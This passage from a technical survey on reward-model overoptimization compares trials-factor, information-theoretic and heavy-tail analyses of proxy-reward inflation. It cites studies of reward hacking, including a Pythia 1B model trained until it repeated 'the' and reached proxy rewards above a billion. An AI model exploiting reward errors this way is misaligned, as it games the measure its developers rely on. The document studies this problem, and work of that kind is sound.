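where Z is a standard normal variable, j runs from 1 to d, C(d, j) is the number of ways to choose j of the d dimensions, and the H's are Hermite polynomials: H₀ = 1, H₁ = u, H₂ = u² − 1 and so on. With d = 1 it reduces to the calculation for the line.

A square with sides of 10ℓ has 100 ℓ-sized cells, the same number as the line, but its trials factor is higher, about 304 at 4σ and 455 at 5σ, because peaks can narrow in two directions instead of one. At high levels the trials factor is roughly (uL/(√(2π)·ℓ))ᵈ, so each dimension contributes another factor of u.

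Vitells and Gross tried the method on IceCube, a detector at the South Pole that searches the sky for neutrino sources. They didn't need to know the kernel. For a two-dimensional search that counts both excesses and deficits, the formula has only two unknown constants, so they simulated 20 maps of pure background and measured the average Euler characteristic at two low levels. The averages were 33.5 at q = 0 and 94.6 at q = 1, where q is the squared significance. Solving two equations then gave constants of 33 and 123. The resulting p-values agreed with those from about 200,000 full simulations, and the agreement improved as the p-values got smaller.

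One of their background maps had a point above 4σ, although the map contained no source. With their constants, the formula gives a probability of about 0.18 that some point on the map is at least that high. The local p-value is 0.00006, so the trials factor is nearly 2,800.

The approximation has good mathematical support when the errors are Gaussian. *Some New Random Field Tools for Spatial Analysis* (2008) puts its error at no more than 5 to 10% when the true probability is below 0.10, though at the time mathematicians had proved a rigorous result only for Gaussian fields with constant variance. *The mean Euler characteristic and excursion probability of Gaussian random fields* (2012) extends the proof to a large class of fields with stationary increments, and *The expected Euler characteristic approximation to excursion probabilities* (2023) treats smooth fields whose variance changes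 from place to place.

### How the maximum grows with dimension

Suppose the action space is a d-dimensional cube with sides 10 correlation lengths long. The simplest count gives 10ᵈ regions, which is 10¹⁰⁰ when d = 100. But the maximum of N independent Gaussian errors grows only as √(2 ln N), so even with 10¹⁰⁰ regions it is about 21 standard deviations.

| Dimensions d | Regions, N = 10ᵈ | √(2 ln N) | Typical maximum from the Euler characteristic |
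|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| 10 | 10¹⁰ | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 21 | 31 |

The third column illustrates the usual argument that a crude count is good enough. The last column gives the level at which the expected Euler characteristic is ln 2, which the maximum exceeds about half the time. Comparing the two shows that the argument fails in 100 dimensions, where the crude count gives a maximum about 30% too low. A cube with sides of length ℓ has a diagonal of 10ℓ in 100 dimensions, so its opposite corners have practically unrelated errors, and treating it as one region misses most of the independent chances inside it. It would take about 10²⁰⁹ independent draws to get a maximum of 31.

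Overestimating the dimension is therefore a much worse mistake than miscounting along a line. A developer who believes that the reward model's error varies in 100 independent directions will expect spurious maxima of 31 standard deviations somewhere. With 10 directions, the figure is 8. Both figures assume that the error stays Gaussian far beyond any level at which anyone could check.

Simulating a few null data sets and counting at a low level becomes impractical long before 100 dimensions. Ananiev and Read's rule of thumb was to space grid points at most a third of the correlation length ℓ apart. In a ten-dimensional cube with sides of 10ℓ, that means 30¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹⁴, evaluations of the reward model for each simulation, so the developer has to know the kernel and use the formula instead.

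### Counting distinguishable actions

Cubes and correlation lengths require actions to have coordinates. A more general count starts from the reward model's errors and defines the distance between two actions as the root-mean-square difference between their errors, √E[(X_s − X_t)²]. Two actions are at distance zero if their errors are always equal, however different the actions look. *Majorizing Measures for the Optimizer* (2020) recalls Vladimir Sudakov's theorem that these distances alone determine the expected maximum of a Gaussian process.

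The covering number N(ε) is the smallest number of balls of radius ε, centred on actions, that together contain every action. It counts the actions one can tell apart at resolution ε. Guédon and Prochno (2024), in *Talagrand's mathematical journey to the Abel Prize 2024*, give the two classical bounds based on it:

- Sudakov's lower bound: E[max] ≥ c·ε·√(log N(ε)), for every ε.
- Richard Dudley's upper bound: E[max] ≤ C·∫√(log N(ε)) dε, with ε running from 0 to infinity.

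Here c and C are constants that do not depend on the process.

Sudakov's bound comes from comparing the errors with independent ones. If N actions are each at least ε from all the others, their errors are at least as far apart as independent errors with standard deviation ε/√2, which are exactly ε apart. Moving Gaussian errors further apart can't lower their expected maximum, so the expected maximum is at least (ε/√2)·m(N), where m(N) is the expected maximum of N independent standard normal variables. On the line of length 100ℓ, points spaced 2.5ℓ apart give N = 41 and a lower bound of 2.1. The actual average maximum is about 2.6.

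Adding up the tail probabilities of all actions gives no useful upper bound, because the sum grows without limit as the actions are packed more densely. Dudley's method, called chaining, reaches each action in steps. It starts from a single action, moves to the nearest member of a small net spread over the space, then to the nearest member of a finer net, and so on. The early steps are long but few, and the later steps are numerous but so short that the error changes little across each one. Adding probabilities separately at each level therefore adds little to the bound, and the total stays finite. *AI4SLT* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of Dudley's bound that does not require Gaussian errors, only that differences between errors have tails no heavier than Gaussian.

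On a plot of √(log N(ε)) against ε, Dudley's bound is proportional to the area under the curve and Sudakov's to the area of the largest rectangle that fits beneath it. The two can differ widely, and covering numbers alone are not enough to close the gap. Michel Talagrand closed it with generic chaining, which adds up the steps to each action and then takes the largest total, whereas Dudley's bound adds up the largest step at each level. Talagrand's upper and lower bounds match up to a constant factor. They therefore establish how the maximum grows but not the constant, which a developer needs to decide whether to deduct 3σ or 6σ.

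The gap matters in a case close to a real reward model. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, and training leaves an independent standard normal error gᵢ in each weight. An action with features xᵢ then has error Σxᵢgᵢ. If the available actions fill an ellipsoid with half-axes aᵢ, the largest error is √(Σaᵢ²gᵢ²), which averages at most √(Σaᵢ²). Dudley's bound is not always sharp for such ellipsoids. With 1,000 half-axes of length 1, the largest error averages about 31.6. With half-axes of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/1,000, it averages at most 1.28. Both spaces have 1,000 dimensions and infinitely many actions, but the largest error depends on how far actions can vary in the directions where the weights are wrong.

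### Confidence widths in bandit algorithms

Some algorithms already use such counts. In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses an action and sees a noisy reward. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, analyse GP-UCB, which fits a Gaussian process to the rewards seen so far and chooses the action with the highest value of μ + √β·σ. Here μ is the estimated reward and σ its standard deviation. √β must be large enough that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no action's true reward is ever more than √β standard deviations from its estimate. GP-UCB adds the margin √β·σ so that it tries uncertain actions and learns from them. A developer with a fixed reward model would subtract the margin instead, but would face the same problem of choosing its size.

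For a finite set D of actions, Srinivas and colleagues set β = 2 ln(|D|t²π²/6δ) in round t. This is a Bonferroni correction over actions and rounds. *Bayesian Analysis of Combinatorial Gaussian Process Bandits* (2023) still uses the logarithm of the number of actions in the same way.

One of their experiments shows how much this can overcount. They searched 1,000 points between 0 and 1 with a correlation length of 0.2, so the interval spanned only five correlation lengths. For 90% confidence in a single round, the Bonferroni correction gives a width of 4.3σ, while Rice's formula, applied to the process before any data arrive, gives 2.4σ. The formula for β also allows for repeated rounds, so the width in the experiment rose from 4.4σ in the first round to 6.9σ in the thousandth. Srinivas and colleagues found that the algorithm did better with β divided by 5, which makes the width 2.2 times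 smaller. This is consistent with the correction counting the same few regions repeatedly, although they tuned β for high reward, not for accurate error bars.

For a continuous cube of side r in d dimensions, their β contains the term 2d·ln(t²dbr·√ln(4da/δ)), where a and b describe how steep the function is likely to be. The product br corresponds to L/ℓ. The width therefore grows slightly faster than √d, as the typical maximum does in the table of dimensions.

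Contal and Vayatis (2016), in *Stochastic Process Bandits*, replace the grid with chaining. Their algorithm builds a tree of increasingly fine nets and searches deeper levels in later rounds, so the error from ignoring the actions in between shrinks along with the uncertainty. It needs only a distance between actions, not coordinates. They also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to a constant, so the tree gives the right size even for ellipsoids, where covering numbers can give the wrong size. *Experimental Design for Regret Minimization in Linear Bandits* (2020) does something similar for rewards that are linear in d features. Its measure of difficulty is at most a constant times the smaller of d·ln|X| and d², where |X| is the number of actions, so adding actions no longer raises this limit once ln|X| exceeds d.

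These algorithms are the best evidence that the first position can work in a continuous space. Their designers, however, choose the kernel or estimate it from direct measurements of the quantity they want to maximize. In another experiment, Srinivas and colleagues estimated the covariances between 46 temperature sensors from two thirds of the recorded data and tested on the rest. Doing the same for a reward model would require many measurements of its error, and these require gold rewards.

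### What the calculation assumes

Stationarity is the least plausible assumption for a reward model, whose errors are presumably smaller near responses like those in its training data and larger elsewhere. Suppose that a space has 10,000 independent regions and that in 100 of them the error has twice the usual standard deviation. The largest error in those 100 averages 5.0 times the usual standard deviation, compared with 3.85 in the other 9,900. So 1% of the space largely determines the maximum, and counting the other regions adds little. Without stationarity, a developer also cannot simulate part of the space and extrapolate to the rest. Vitells and Gross extrapolated successfully from one eighteenth of their map, but only because the neutrino background is the same in every direction around the axis.

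Rice's formula also needs a smooth process. If the kernel falls off linearly at short distances, as exp(−r/ℓ) does, the curve is so jagged that each crossing of a level has infinitely many others nearby, and the expected number of upcrossings is infinite. The maximum is still finite, but counting upcrossings no longer gives a useful bound on it. Srinivas and colleagues conjectured that their result for continuous spaces would fail for this kernel. Contal and Vayatis's chaining argument covers it, though they could not derive a convergence rate for it.

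Even among smooth kernels, the count depends on details that are hard to estimate from data. Rasmussen and Williams report that the statistician Michael Stein argues the squared-exponential kernel is unrealistically smooth for many physical processes and prefers the Matérn family of kernels. The Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter 3/2 gives √3 times as many upcrossings as the squared-exponential kernel for the same ℓ. In ten dimensions the factor becomes 3⁵, or 243. The number of upcrossings depends on the kernel's curvature at zero distance, and a developer would need the errors of many nearly identical actions to estimate that curvature. Brain-imaging researchers, who have used this theory for decades, had serious problems with assumptions about the shape of the correlation.

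Srinivas and colleagues also prove a guarantee that does not assume the function is a random draw from a known Gaussian process. It holds for any fixed function whose roughness, as measured by the kernel, is below a known limit, but the width is much larger. Their β is then at least 300γ·ln³(t/δ), where γ is the most information, in nats, that the observations so far could give about the function. With γ = 1, t = 1,000 and δ = 0.1, the width is at least 480 standard deviations, which is too large to use for correcting a score. They did not try to optimize the constants, so this figure is a poor guide to the smallest width achievable.

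Distance is hard to define for text. Inserting "not" into a sentence changes one word but may reverse its meaning, so responses that are close in spelling can be far apart in error. Rasmussen and Williams discuss kernels for strings, but whether any of them matches a reward model's errors is an empirical question. In principle, the root-mean-square distance avoids this question, because a developer could estimate it by retraining the model on resampled comparisons and recording how differently two responses' scores vary across the copies. But ten retrained copies give a covariance matrix of rank at most ten, however many responses they score, so the estimate would make the errors look far simpler than they may be. It would also cover only the responses the developer scored, and without a distance that extends to unseen responses, the developer could not count anything beyond that sample.

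The last assumption is that the search finds the global maximum. Srinivas and colleagues concede that even their own index may be hard to maximize over an infinite space because it has many local peaks, and they rely on search heuristics that work well in practice. In the 100-dimensional cube, an error of 31 standard deviations probably exists, but the best of 10,000 random draws from that cube has an expected error of only 3.85 standard deviations. A policy that climbs towards higher scores may find much larger errors than random draws do, but it isn't guaranteed to get near 31. If it doesn't, the upper bound from counting regions is far above the actual inflation.

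The usual bounds on the maximum of a Gaussian process become infinite when the space is unbounded. *Posterior Sampling Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes for Continuous Control* (Flynn, Watson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem in control tasks where random noise can push a system into any state. It first proves that, with high probability, the states its algorithm visits stay within a ball whose radius grows only logarithmically with time. It then applies chaining inside that ball, which works because the bound only has to cover the part of the space that the search reaches. The kernel need not be differentiable.

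## Second position: count the information the search uses

Even 10,000 random draws from the 100-dimensional cube fall far short of its largest error. Supporters of the second position conclude that the size of the space is irrelevant. A search can exploit a reward model's errors only to the extent that its choice depends on them, and information theory measures that dependence in nats. For the best of 10,000 draws, this limits the inflation to 4.05 standard deviations, whether the cube has one dimension or a hundred.

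### A bound that ignores the space

Take one prompt and one trained reward model, so that every response has a fixed error. Let X be a response's error minus the average error under the reference policy, and let K be the KL divergence of the optimized policy π from the reference policy. The inflation is then the average of X under π. An inequality due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan relates this average to K. For any δ > 0,

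δ·E_π[X] ≤ K + ln E_ref[e^(δX)].

The proof uses a tilted policy, which is the reference policy with its probabilities multiplied by e^(δX) and rescaled to sum to 1. The KL divergence of π from this tilted policy equals the right side of the inequality minus the left, and a KL divergence is never negative.

Now suppose the error is sub-Gaussian with width σ under the reference policy, which means that E_ref[e^(δX)] ≤ e^(σ²δ²/2) for every δ. A Gaussian error satisfies this with σ equal to its standard deviation, and every bounded error satisfies it for some σ. Substituting this, dividing by δ and choosing the best δ, as in the argument for the largest of N errors, gives

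inflation ≤ σ√(2K).

This is the earlier bound with K in place of ln N. It does not include the number of candidates, a correlation length or a dimension, and it applies to any search method. With many prompts, it also holds for the average inflation and the average K if σ is the same for every prompt.

Some policies reach the bound. If the error is Gaussian, the tilted policy raises the average error by δσ² with a KL divergence of δ²σ²/2 nats, so the inflation is exactly σ√(2K). The ideal solution of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty has the same form, but with the proxy reward in the exponent instead of the error. When all responses are equally good, the proxy reward varies only because of error, so ideal training inflates the score as much as its KL divergence allows.

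### From nats to a number of trials

Setting σ√(2K) equal to σ√(2 ln N) gives N = e^K. For best-of-1,000, K is 5.91 nats, so e^K is about 370 and the bound is 3.44σ. If the responses are equally good and the errors are Gaussian, the true inflation is 3.24σ, so the bound is only 6% too high. The usual formula, σ√(2 ln 1,000), gives 3.72σ.

The effective number is below 1,000 because √(2 ln N) overestimates the largest of N errors. The formula gives 3.44σ for 370 independent draws, but it takes about 2,000 for the largest error to average that much. So e^K is an upper limit on the number of trials only if the analyst uses the square-root formula to convert trials into inflation.

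It also bounds only the average error, and would be badly wrong as a trials factor for p-values. Suppose the reference policy produces some disastrous response once in a billion samples. Best-of-1,000 multiplies the probability of any response by at most 1,000, so it produces the disaster at most once in a million samples. Another policy with the same KL divergence of 5.91 nats could produce that response about 31% of the time and otherwise behave like the reference policy. The largest value of π(y)/π_ref(y) limits how much a small probability can grow, while the KL divergence limits only the average of the ratio's logarithm.

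### How much of the information concerns the errors

Russo and Zou (2016), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, prove a bound that depends more directly on how the search uses the errors. An analyst has m estimates, each correct on average, and reports one of them after looking at the data in any way. If every estimate's error is sub-Gaussian with width σ, the reported estimate is too high by at most σ√(2I) on average, where I is the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the estimates. I is zero if the choice is independent of the estimates and grows as the choice depends more strongly on them.

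The randomness in this bound comes from the data. Retraining a reward model on fresh comparisons would give every response a new error, and σ measures how much the error of a single response would vary across retrainings. In the bound based on KL divergence, the reward model is fixed and σ measures how much its error varies from one response to another. The two values of σ need not be equal.

If the analyst picks the highest of 1,000 independent Gaussian estimates with the same true value, I is ln 1,000, or 6.91 nats, and the bound is again 3.72σ. If the analyst instead picks at random from the top ten, I falls to ln(1,000/10) = 4.61 nats, and the bound falls to 3.03σ.

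Real differences in quality also lower the information I. Russo and Zou simulated 1,000 candidates, one of which was truly better than the rest by 1 to 4 standard deviations. Both the bias and the bound fell as its advantage grew. At an advantage of 4, the better candidate is selected 76% of the time and I is only 2.2 nats, which gives a bound of 2.1σ. The actual bias is 1.1σ.

If we train a separate policy on each of many reward models that differ only in their errors, the average KL divergence of these policies from the reference policy equals the mutual information I plus the KL divergence of the average policy from the reference policy. The second term measures changes that training would make regardless of the errors. Mutual information is therefore never larger than the average KL divergence, and it can be much smaller.

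Suppose a reward model rightly favours answers that open with a one-line summary, which the reference policy writes once in 1,000 answers. A policy that always writes one, but is otherwise unchanged, has a KL divergence K of 6.9 nats from the reference. That allows e^K = 1,000 trials and an inflation of 3.7σ. If the reward model's average error is the same for answers with and without a summary, the actual inflation is zero. So e^K can be far too high a count of trials, and a developer who only knows K can't tell by how much.

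Even a bound based on mutual information can overstate the bias. Russo and Zou describe an analyst who uses the first estimate to decide which of the others to report. If the estimates are independent, the reported one is unbiased, even though the choice depends entirely on the data. They also prove that when the analyst picks the highest of several independent Gaussian estimates, the average squared error is at least I/8 − 2.5, in units of σ². The error must therefore eventually grow with the information, but this lower bound is below zero until I exceeds 20 nats, which would take nearly 500 million equally good candidates.

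The information bound is infinite when a search returns the exact maximum of a continuous curve, because specifying one point on a continuum takes infinitely many nats. The largest error on the line of length 100ℓ nevertheless averages only 2.6σ. One remedy is to round the chosen point to the nearest of 100 positions, spaced one correlation length apart. The rounded choice uses at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats, which limits its average error to 3.0σ, and rounding lowers the error by only about 0.1σ. But choosing a sensible spacing requires knowing how quickly the error varies, which is what supporters of the first position were trying to estimate.

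If information causes inflation, adding randomness to the choice should reduce the inflation. Russo and Zou tested this by selecting 100 candidates from a pool of 1,000 with real value and 100,000 with none. Instead of taking the top 100, they drew candidates with probabilities proportional to e^(2φ), where φ is the estimate. This lowered the bias considerably. It also picked fewer of the good candidates when their advantage was moderate, but barely affected accuracy once the advantage reached 4 standard deviations. In *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) study the same kind of weighted draw over n responses sampled from a language model. They find that it reduces overoptimization, especially when the reward model is poor.

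### A trials factor for a procedure nobody can describe

Bonferroni's correction requires a list of the tests that someone might have run. A researcher who looks at some results, has an idea and tests it on the same data often has no such list. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that the correction can work without one if the researcher learns only a limited amount from the data. If the earlier results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible sets of results, so the researcher could go on to choose at most 2^k tests. Dividing the significance threshold by 2^k corrects for all of them, however the researcher chooses.

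The same paper extends the argument to results that are long but depend only weakly on the data. It measures this dependence by max-information, the smallest k for which no result makes any data set more than 2^k times as probable as it was before. The approximate version allows this limit to fail with a small probability β. *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) shows that a p-value threshold of (α − β)/2^k keeps the false-positive rate at or below α. A test chosen without looking at the data would pass by chance with probability no greater than the threshold. Choosing the test after looking at the data multiplies that probability by at most 2^k and adds at most β, so the total is at most α. With α = 0.05, β = 0.01 and k = 10 bits, the threshold is about 0.00004.

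A developer could use this method when checking several reward models against one held-out set of human comparisons. If each check returns only "pass" or "fail", ten checks reveal at most ten bits, so the correction factor is 1,024. Dwork and colleagues point out that the results can be recorded in even fewer bits when one of the two answers is rare. A series of 100 checks with at most two failures has only 5,051 possible outcomes, so recording it takes 12.3 bits instead of 100.

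Counting checks instead of information can be badly misleading. Smith (2017), in *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis*, describes an analyst who asks how well each of k features predicts a label in n examples, then takes a majority vote of the features that did better than chance. On random data, the combined rule's apparent success exceeds its true success by an amount that grows as √(k/n). If the analyst had fixed all k questions in advance, the largest error would grow only as √((ln k)/n). Information explains the difference, because k yes-or-no answers can pick out any of 2^k rules, and √(ln 2^k) is proportional to √k.

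Noise can keep the max-information low even when the output is long. A procedure is differentially private if changing one data point hardly alters the probability of any output. If that probability changes by at most 1% and the procedure uses 100,000 independent comparisons, a formula that Rogers and colleagues quote gives a max-information of about 15 bits, with β = 0.01. Combining several such procedures requires care, because Rogers and colleagues construct a case where a short output, followed by a procedure that satisfies a slightly weaker form of differential privacy, reveals the entire data set.

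*Mitigating Bias in Adaptive Data Gathering via Differential Privacy* (Neel and Roth, 2018) extends these corrections to the data that bandit algorithms gather. It treats every possible reward as if it were already in a table before the algorithm starts, so that each choice is a query on fixed data. The p-value correction then applies as long as the algorithm's choices are differentially private with respect to the rewards. Ordinary reward-model training and policy optimization do not guarantee this privacy.

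Maximal leakage is a closely related measure. *A New Approach to Adaptive Data Analysis and Learning via Maximal Leakage* (Esposito, Gastpar and Issa, 2019) shows that a leakage of L nats multiplies the false-positive probability by at most e^L, with no additional β. For a choice among N tests, L is at most ln N, which gives Bonferroni's correction. Maximal leakage is often easier to calculate than max-information because it depends on which data sets are possible but not on how probable they are.

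The measures can disagree sharply. The table compares them for an analyst who picks the highest of 1,000 independent Gaussian estimates.

| Measure | All equally good | One better by 4 standard deviations | What it limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 6.9 nats | 2.2 nats | Average error |
| Maximal leakage | 6.9 nats | 6.9 nats | False-positive probability |
| Max-information (β = 0) | 6.9 nats | 8.4 nats | False-positive probability |

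Max-information rises because it depends on the most revealing outcome. When one candidate is much better, each of the others wins only about once in 4,200 data sets, so a win by one of them reveals a lot about the data. Russo and Zou consider the rise counterintuitive, since the bias falls at the same time.

But mutual information is a poor basis for correcting p-values. A procedure that reveals 1,000 bits 1% of the time and nothing otherwise has a mutual information of only about 10 bits, yet when it does reveal them, an analyst could find a test that passes almost any threshold. The best general upper limit Smith knows of for the false-positive probability is (k + 1)/log₂(1/γ), for k bits of mutual information and a threshold γ. With 10 bits and a 5σ threshold, this limit is 0.51. A max-information of 10 bits would limit the probability to 0.0003.

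### Guarantees for language models

Youssef Mroueh's *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* applies the σ√(2K) bound to reward. If the proxy reward is sub-Gaussian with width σ under the reference policy, no policy at KL divergence K from it can raise the average reward by more than σ√(2K). Mroueh emphasizes that a better training algorithm cannot get around this limit. Earlier papers had often observed that reward grows roughly as √K, and his result gives a reason it should not grow faster.

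The same theorem applies to the error, since its proof works for any sub-Gaussian quantity. The real improvement is therefore at least the measured gain in proxy reward minus σ√(2K), where σ is now the width of the error. For best-of-1,000 in the Gaussian model, with half the variance of the proxy reward due to error, the gain in proxy reward is 3.24s and the width of the error is 0.71s, where s is the standard deviation of the proxy reward. The inflation is then at most 2.43s, so the gold reward must rise by at least 0.81s. The actual rise is 1.62s, so the guarantee is conservative but still useful.

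Mroueh also tries to explain why gold reward eventually falls, as Gao and colleagues observed. He assumes that the proxy overrates responses more as policies move away from the reference policy, at least in proportion to a KL divergence. Subtracting this term from the square-root limit gives a limit on the gold reward that can turn downward. But because he assumes the growing overestimation, the result describes what it would do and gives no independent reason to expect it.

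To use any of these guarantees, a developer has to measure σ under the reference policy. Measuring it after optimization can make the inflation look dangerously small. If training has made the policy produce the same overrated response every time, the errors have no spread, and the formula would give an inflation of zero.

A sample from the reference policy may not be enough either, because σ has to describe errors far above the average. The bound depends mainly on errors about √(2K)σ above the average. For best-of-1,000, that level is 3.4σ. If the errors are Gaussian, about one response in 3,400 exceeds it, so a developer could check a reasonable number of them. If reinforcement learning moves the policy 50 nats, the level rises to 10σ. Under the Gaussian assumption, only about one response in 10²³ would exceed that, so no sample could show whether the assumption still holds there.

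Slightly heavier tails raise the limit considerably. For errors whose tails lie between Gaussian and exponential, Mroueh's bound has an extra term, cK, where c describes how slowly the tail falls. With c = 0.5σ, the limit rises from 3.4σ to 6.4σ for best-of-1,000, and from 10σ to 35σ at 50 nats. If the tail falls more slowly than any exponential, neither σ nor c exists and the bound gives no limit.

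## Third position: the tail of the error matters more than the number of trials

Supporters of the third position start from the heavy-tailed errors for which the information bound gives no limit. They argue that whether further optimization helps or does harm depends mainly on the shape of the error's tail, so a developer could know the exact number of trials and still not know which to expect.

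### Three types of maximum

Averages of many independent draws tend towards a Gaussian distribution if the draws have finite variance. The Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem is the counterpart for maxima. It concerns the largest of n independent errors, shifted and rescaled by constants that may depend on n. If the distribution of this rescaled maximum converges to a limiting distribution as n grows, the limit must be one of three types.

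The upper tail of the error distribution determines the type of limit. If the errors have no upper limit and their density falls faster than any power of x, the limit is the Gumbel type, with cumulative distribution exp(−e^(−x)). If the probability of exceeding x falls like x^(−a), the limit is the Fréchet type, exp(−x^(−a)) for positive x. *The Three Extreme Value Distributions* (2020) derives both cases. Errors with a fixed ceiling, such as uniform ones, typically lead to the Weibull type, exp(−(−x)^a) for negative x.

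The Gumbel type includes both light-tailed and heavy-tailed distributions. A table in *Extreme fluctuations in noisy task-completion landscapes on scale-free networks* lists the lognormal under this type with the normal and the exponential, yet a lognormal tail falls more slowly than any exponential. So a developer who knows only that the errors are of Gumbel type can't tell whether the information bound applies.

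The growth of the maximum is more informative. The table shows the average largest error for each distribution, all with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The Laplace distribution is a two-sided exponential.

| Error distribution | Type | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Weibull | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Gaussian | Gumbel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
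| Laplace | Gumbel | 1.6 | 3.2 | 4.8 | 6.4 |
| Pareto, tail x^(−3) | Fréchet | 1.7 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 32.0 |

The Laplace maximum grows like ln n, so each tenfold increase in n adds 1.6. The Pareto maximum grows like the cube root of n. Before shifting and rescaling, it rises tenfold across the table, from 2.9 to 29. Growth can also fall between these two rates. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that for tails of the form exp(−x^θ), the maximum grows as (ln n)^(1/θ), which is (ln n)² when θ is one half.

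At n = 10 the four maxima are close together, so a small experiment reveals little about which row applies. At n = 10,000, a developer who mistakes Pareto errors for Gaussian ones underestimates the largest error by a factor of eight. The number of trials still matters. Counting 1,000 trials when there are 100 overstates the Gaussian maximum by 29% and the Pareto maximum by 150%, so an accurate count helps more in predicting the largest error when the tail is heavy.

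The limiting distributions are inaccurate at practical values of n, at least for Gaussian errors. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) reports an average deviation from the Gumbel approximation of 3 to 4% for n = 32. The approximation is much worse in the far tail. For n = 100, it gives a probability of 0.002 that the largest error exceeds 5 standard deviations, about 70 times the true value of 0.00003. Even at n = 10,000, it gives three times the true value. The exact distribution of the maximum, Φ(x)ⁿ, is just as easy to compute.

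Correlation between errors need not change the type. In *Extreme value statistics of correlated random variables*, Majumdar, Pal and Schehr (2019) explain that if the correlation has a finite range, one can still infer the limit from the independent case. Roughly, one divides the errors into blocks much longer than that range and treats the block maxima as independent. Supporters of the first position do something similar when they count regions. Few exact results exist for strongly correlated errors.

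### High proxy reward at almost no KL divergence

The main paper for the third position is *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, NeurIPS 2024), named after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. As is usual, the paper treats the proxy reward U as the gold reward V plus an error X. It calls a distribution heavy-tailed if e^(tx)·P(X > x) grows without limit as x increases, for every t > 0, which means that the tail decays more slowly than any exponential.

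Their first theorem is that, for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, another distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean while its KL divergence from the original is arbitrarily small.

The proof constructs a distribution with a higher mean error by raising the total probability of errors above a high threshold t to c/t, for some constant c, and scaling down the rest to make room. Since every value above t is at least t, this adds about c or more to the mean. The KL divergence from the original distribution is at most about (c/t)·ln(1/P(X > t)), where X is the error under the original distribution. For a Gaussian tail, the logarithm is about t²/2, so this bound grows with t. For an exponential tail, the logarithm is proportional to t, so the bound stays constant. For a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the bound shrinks to zero as t rises, while the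 mean still increases by about c or more.

For the Pareto errors in the last row of the table, one error in a billion exceeds 1,000 in the original units, and the errors above 1,000 average 1,500. A policy that produces such errors 1% of the time raises the average error by 15, or 17 standard deviations, at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. If the error were Gaussian, the σ√(2K) bound would limit the increase to 0.55 standard deviations at that divergence. A second policy, which produces errors above one million with probability 1 in 100,000, also raises the average by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats. Using e^K to count trials would give 1.2 trials for the first policy and 1.0003 for the second.

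Kwa and colleagues extend the theorem to language models. Generating text appends tokens, and the reward depends only on the finished text, so a policy can produce any reweighting of the reference policy's texts by choosing each token with the right probability. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies therefore have arbitrarily high proxy reward and almost no KL divergence from the reference. If the gold reward is light-tailed, a policy this close to the reference can barely improve it. The argument does not require the error to be independent of the gold reward.

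The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues concede that the result depends on the dynamics of training, and that the reward and the divergence may grow together. They still expect trouble when developers cap the divergence. In their toy model, a policy can adjust the quality of its responses, how often it exploits errors, and how extreme those errors are. Once the exploited errors are very large, giving up some quality lowers the proxy reward only slightly, while exploiting errors less often lowers it a lot.

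### When light tails are enough

The companion theorem shows that if the error X and the gold reward V are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit, then the expected gold reward of the optimal policy grows without limit as the KL penalty β goes to zero. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of each response by a factor proportional to e^(U/β), which equals e^(V/β)·e^(X/β). Because V and X are independent, these two factors act separately, so the policy favours high gold reward just as it would if there were no error. Strictly, the tails must fall faster than exponentially, because with an exponential tail the average of e^(U/β) becomes infinite once β is small enough, and there is no optimal policy.

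Kwa and colleagues find the same contrast without KL divergence by considering responses whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. A response that is one unit better needs an error one unit smaller to reach the threshold. If the error is standard normal, an error above 9 is about 15,000 times as likely as one above 10, so high scorers are overwhelmingly good responses. If the error has a tail of x^(−3), the ratio is only 1.4, and at a threshold of 100 it falls to 1.03. The threshold then selects for error alone, and the expected gold reward returns to the reference policy's average. The theorem for this case assumes that the error and the gold reward are independent and that the gold reward's tail is sufficiently lighter than the error's.

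Exponential errors are an intermediate case, because an extra unit of quality multiplies the chance of passing the threshold by the same factor at every threshold. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that when quality is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential, the expected quality rises to a plateau as the threshold increases. With power-law errors, it rises and then falls back to its starting value.

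A simulation by Kwa and colleagues shows that the gold reward can start to fall only after n becomes large. They gave the gold reward twice the standard deviation of the error and ran best-of-n with n up to 65,536, averaging over 100 trials. With normal errors, the gold reward kept rising. With lognormal errors, and with Student t errors, whose tails follow a power law, it usually began to decline between n = 100 and n = 1,000, though in one of the six combinations it peaked near the upper end of the tested range. A developer who tested only up to n = 50 would have seen steady improvement in all cases.

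They also trained a language model, Pythia 1B, on a reward with an added heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. Training adjusted the KL penalty to keep the divergence near a target, but the model still ended up repeating "the" and reached proxy rewards above a billion. So training can find these policies when the error is easy to exploit. The experiment gives little evidence about errors that developers did not plant.

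### Measuring the tails of reward models

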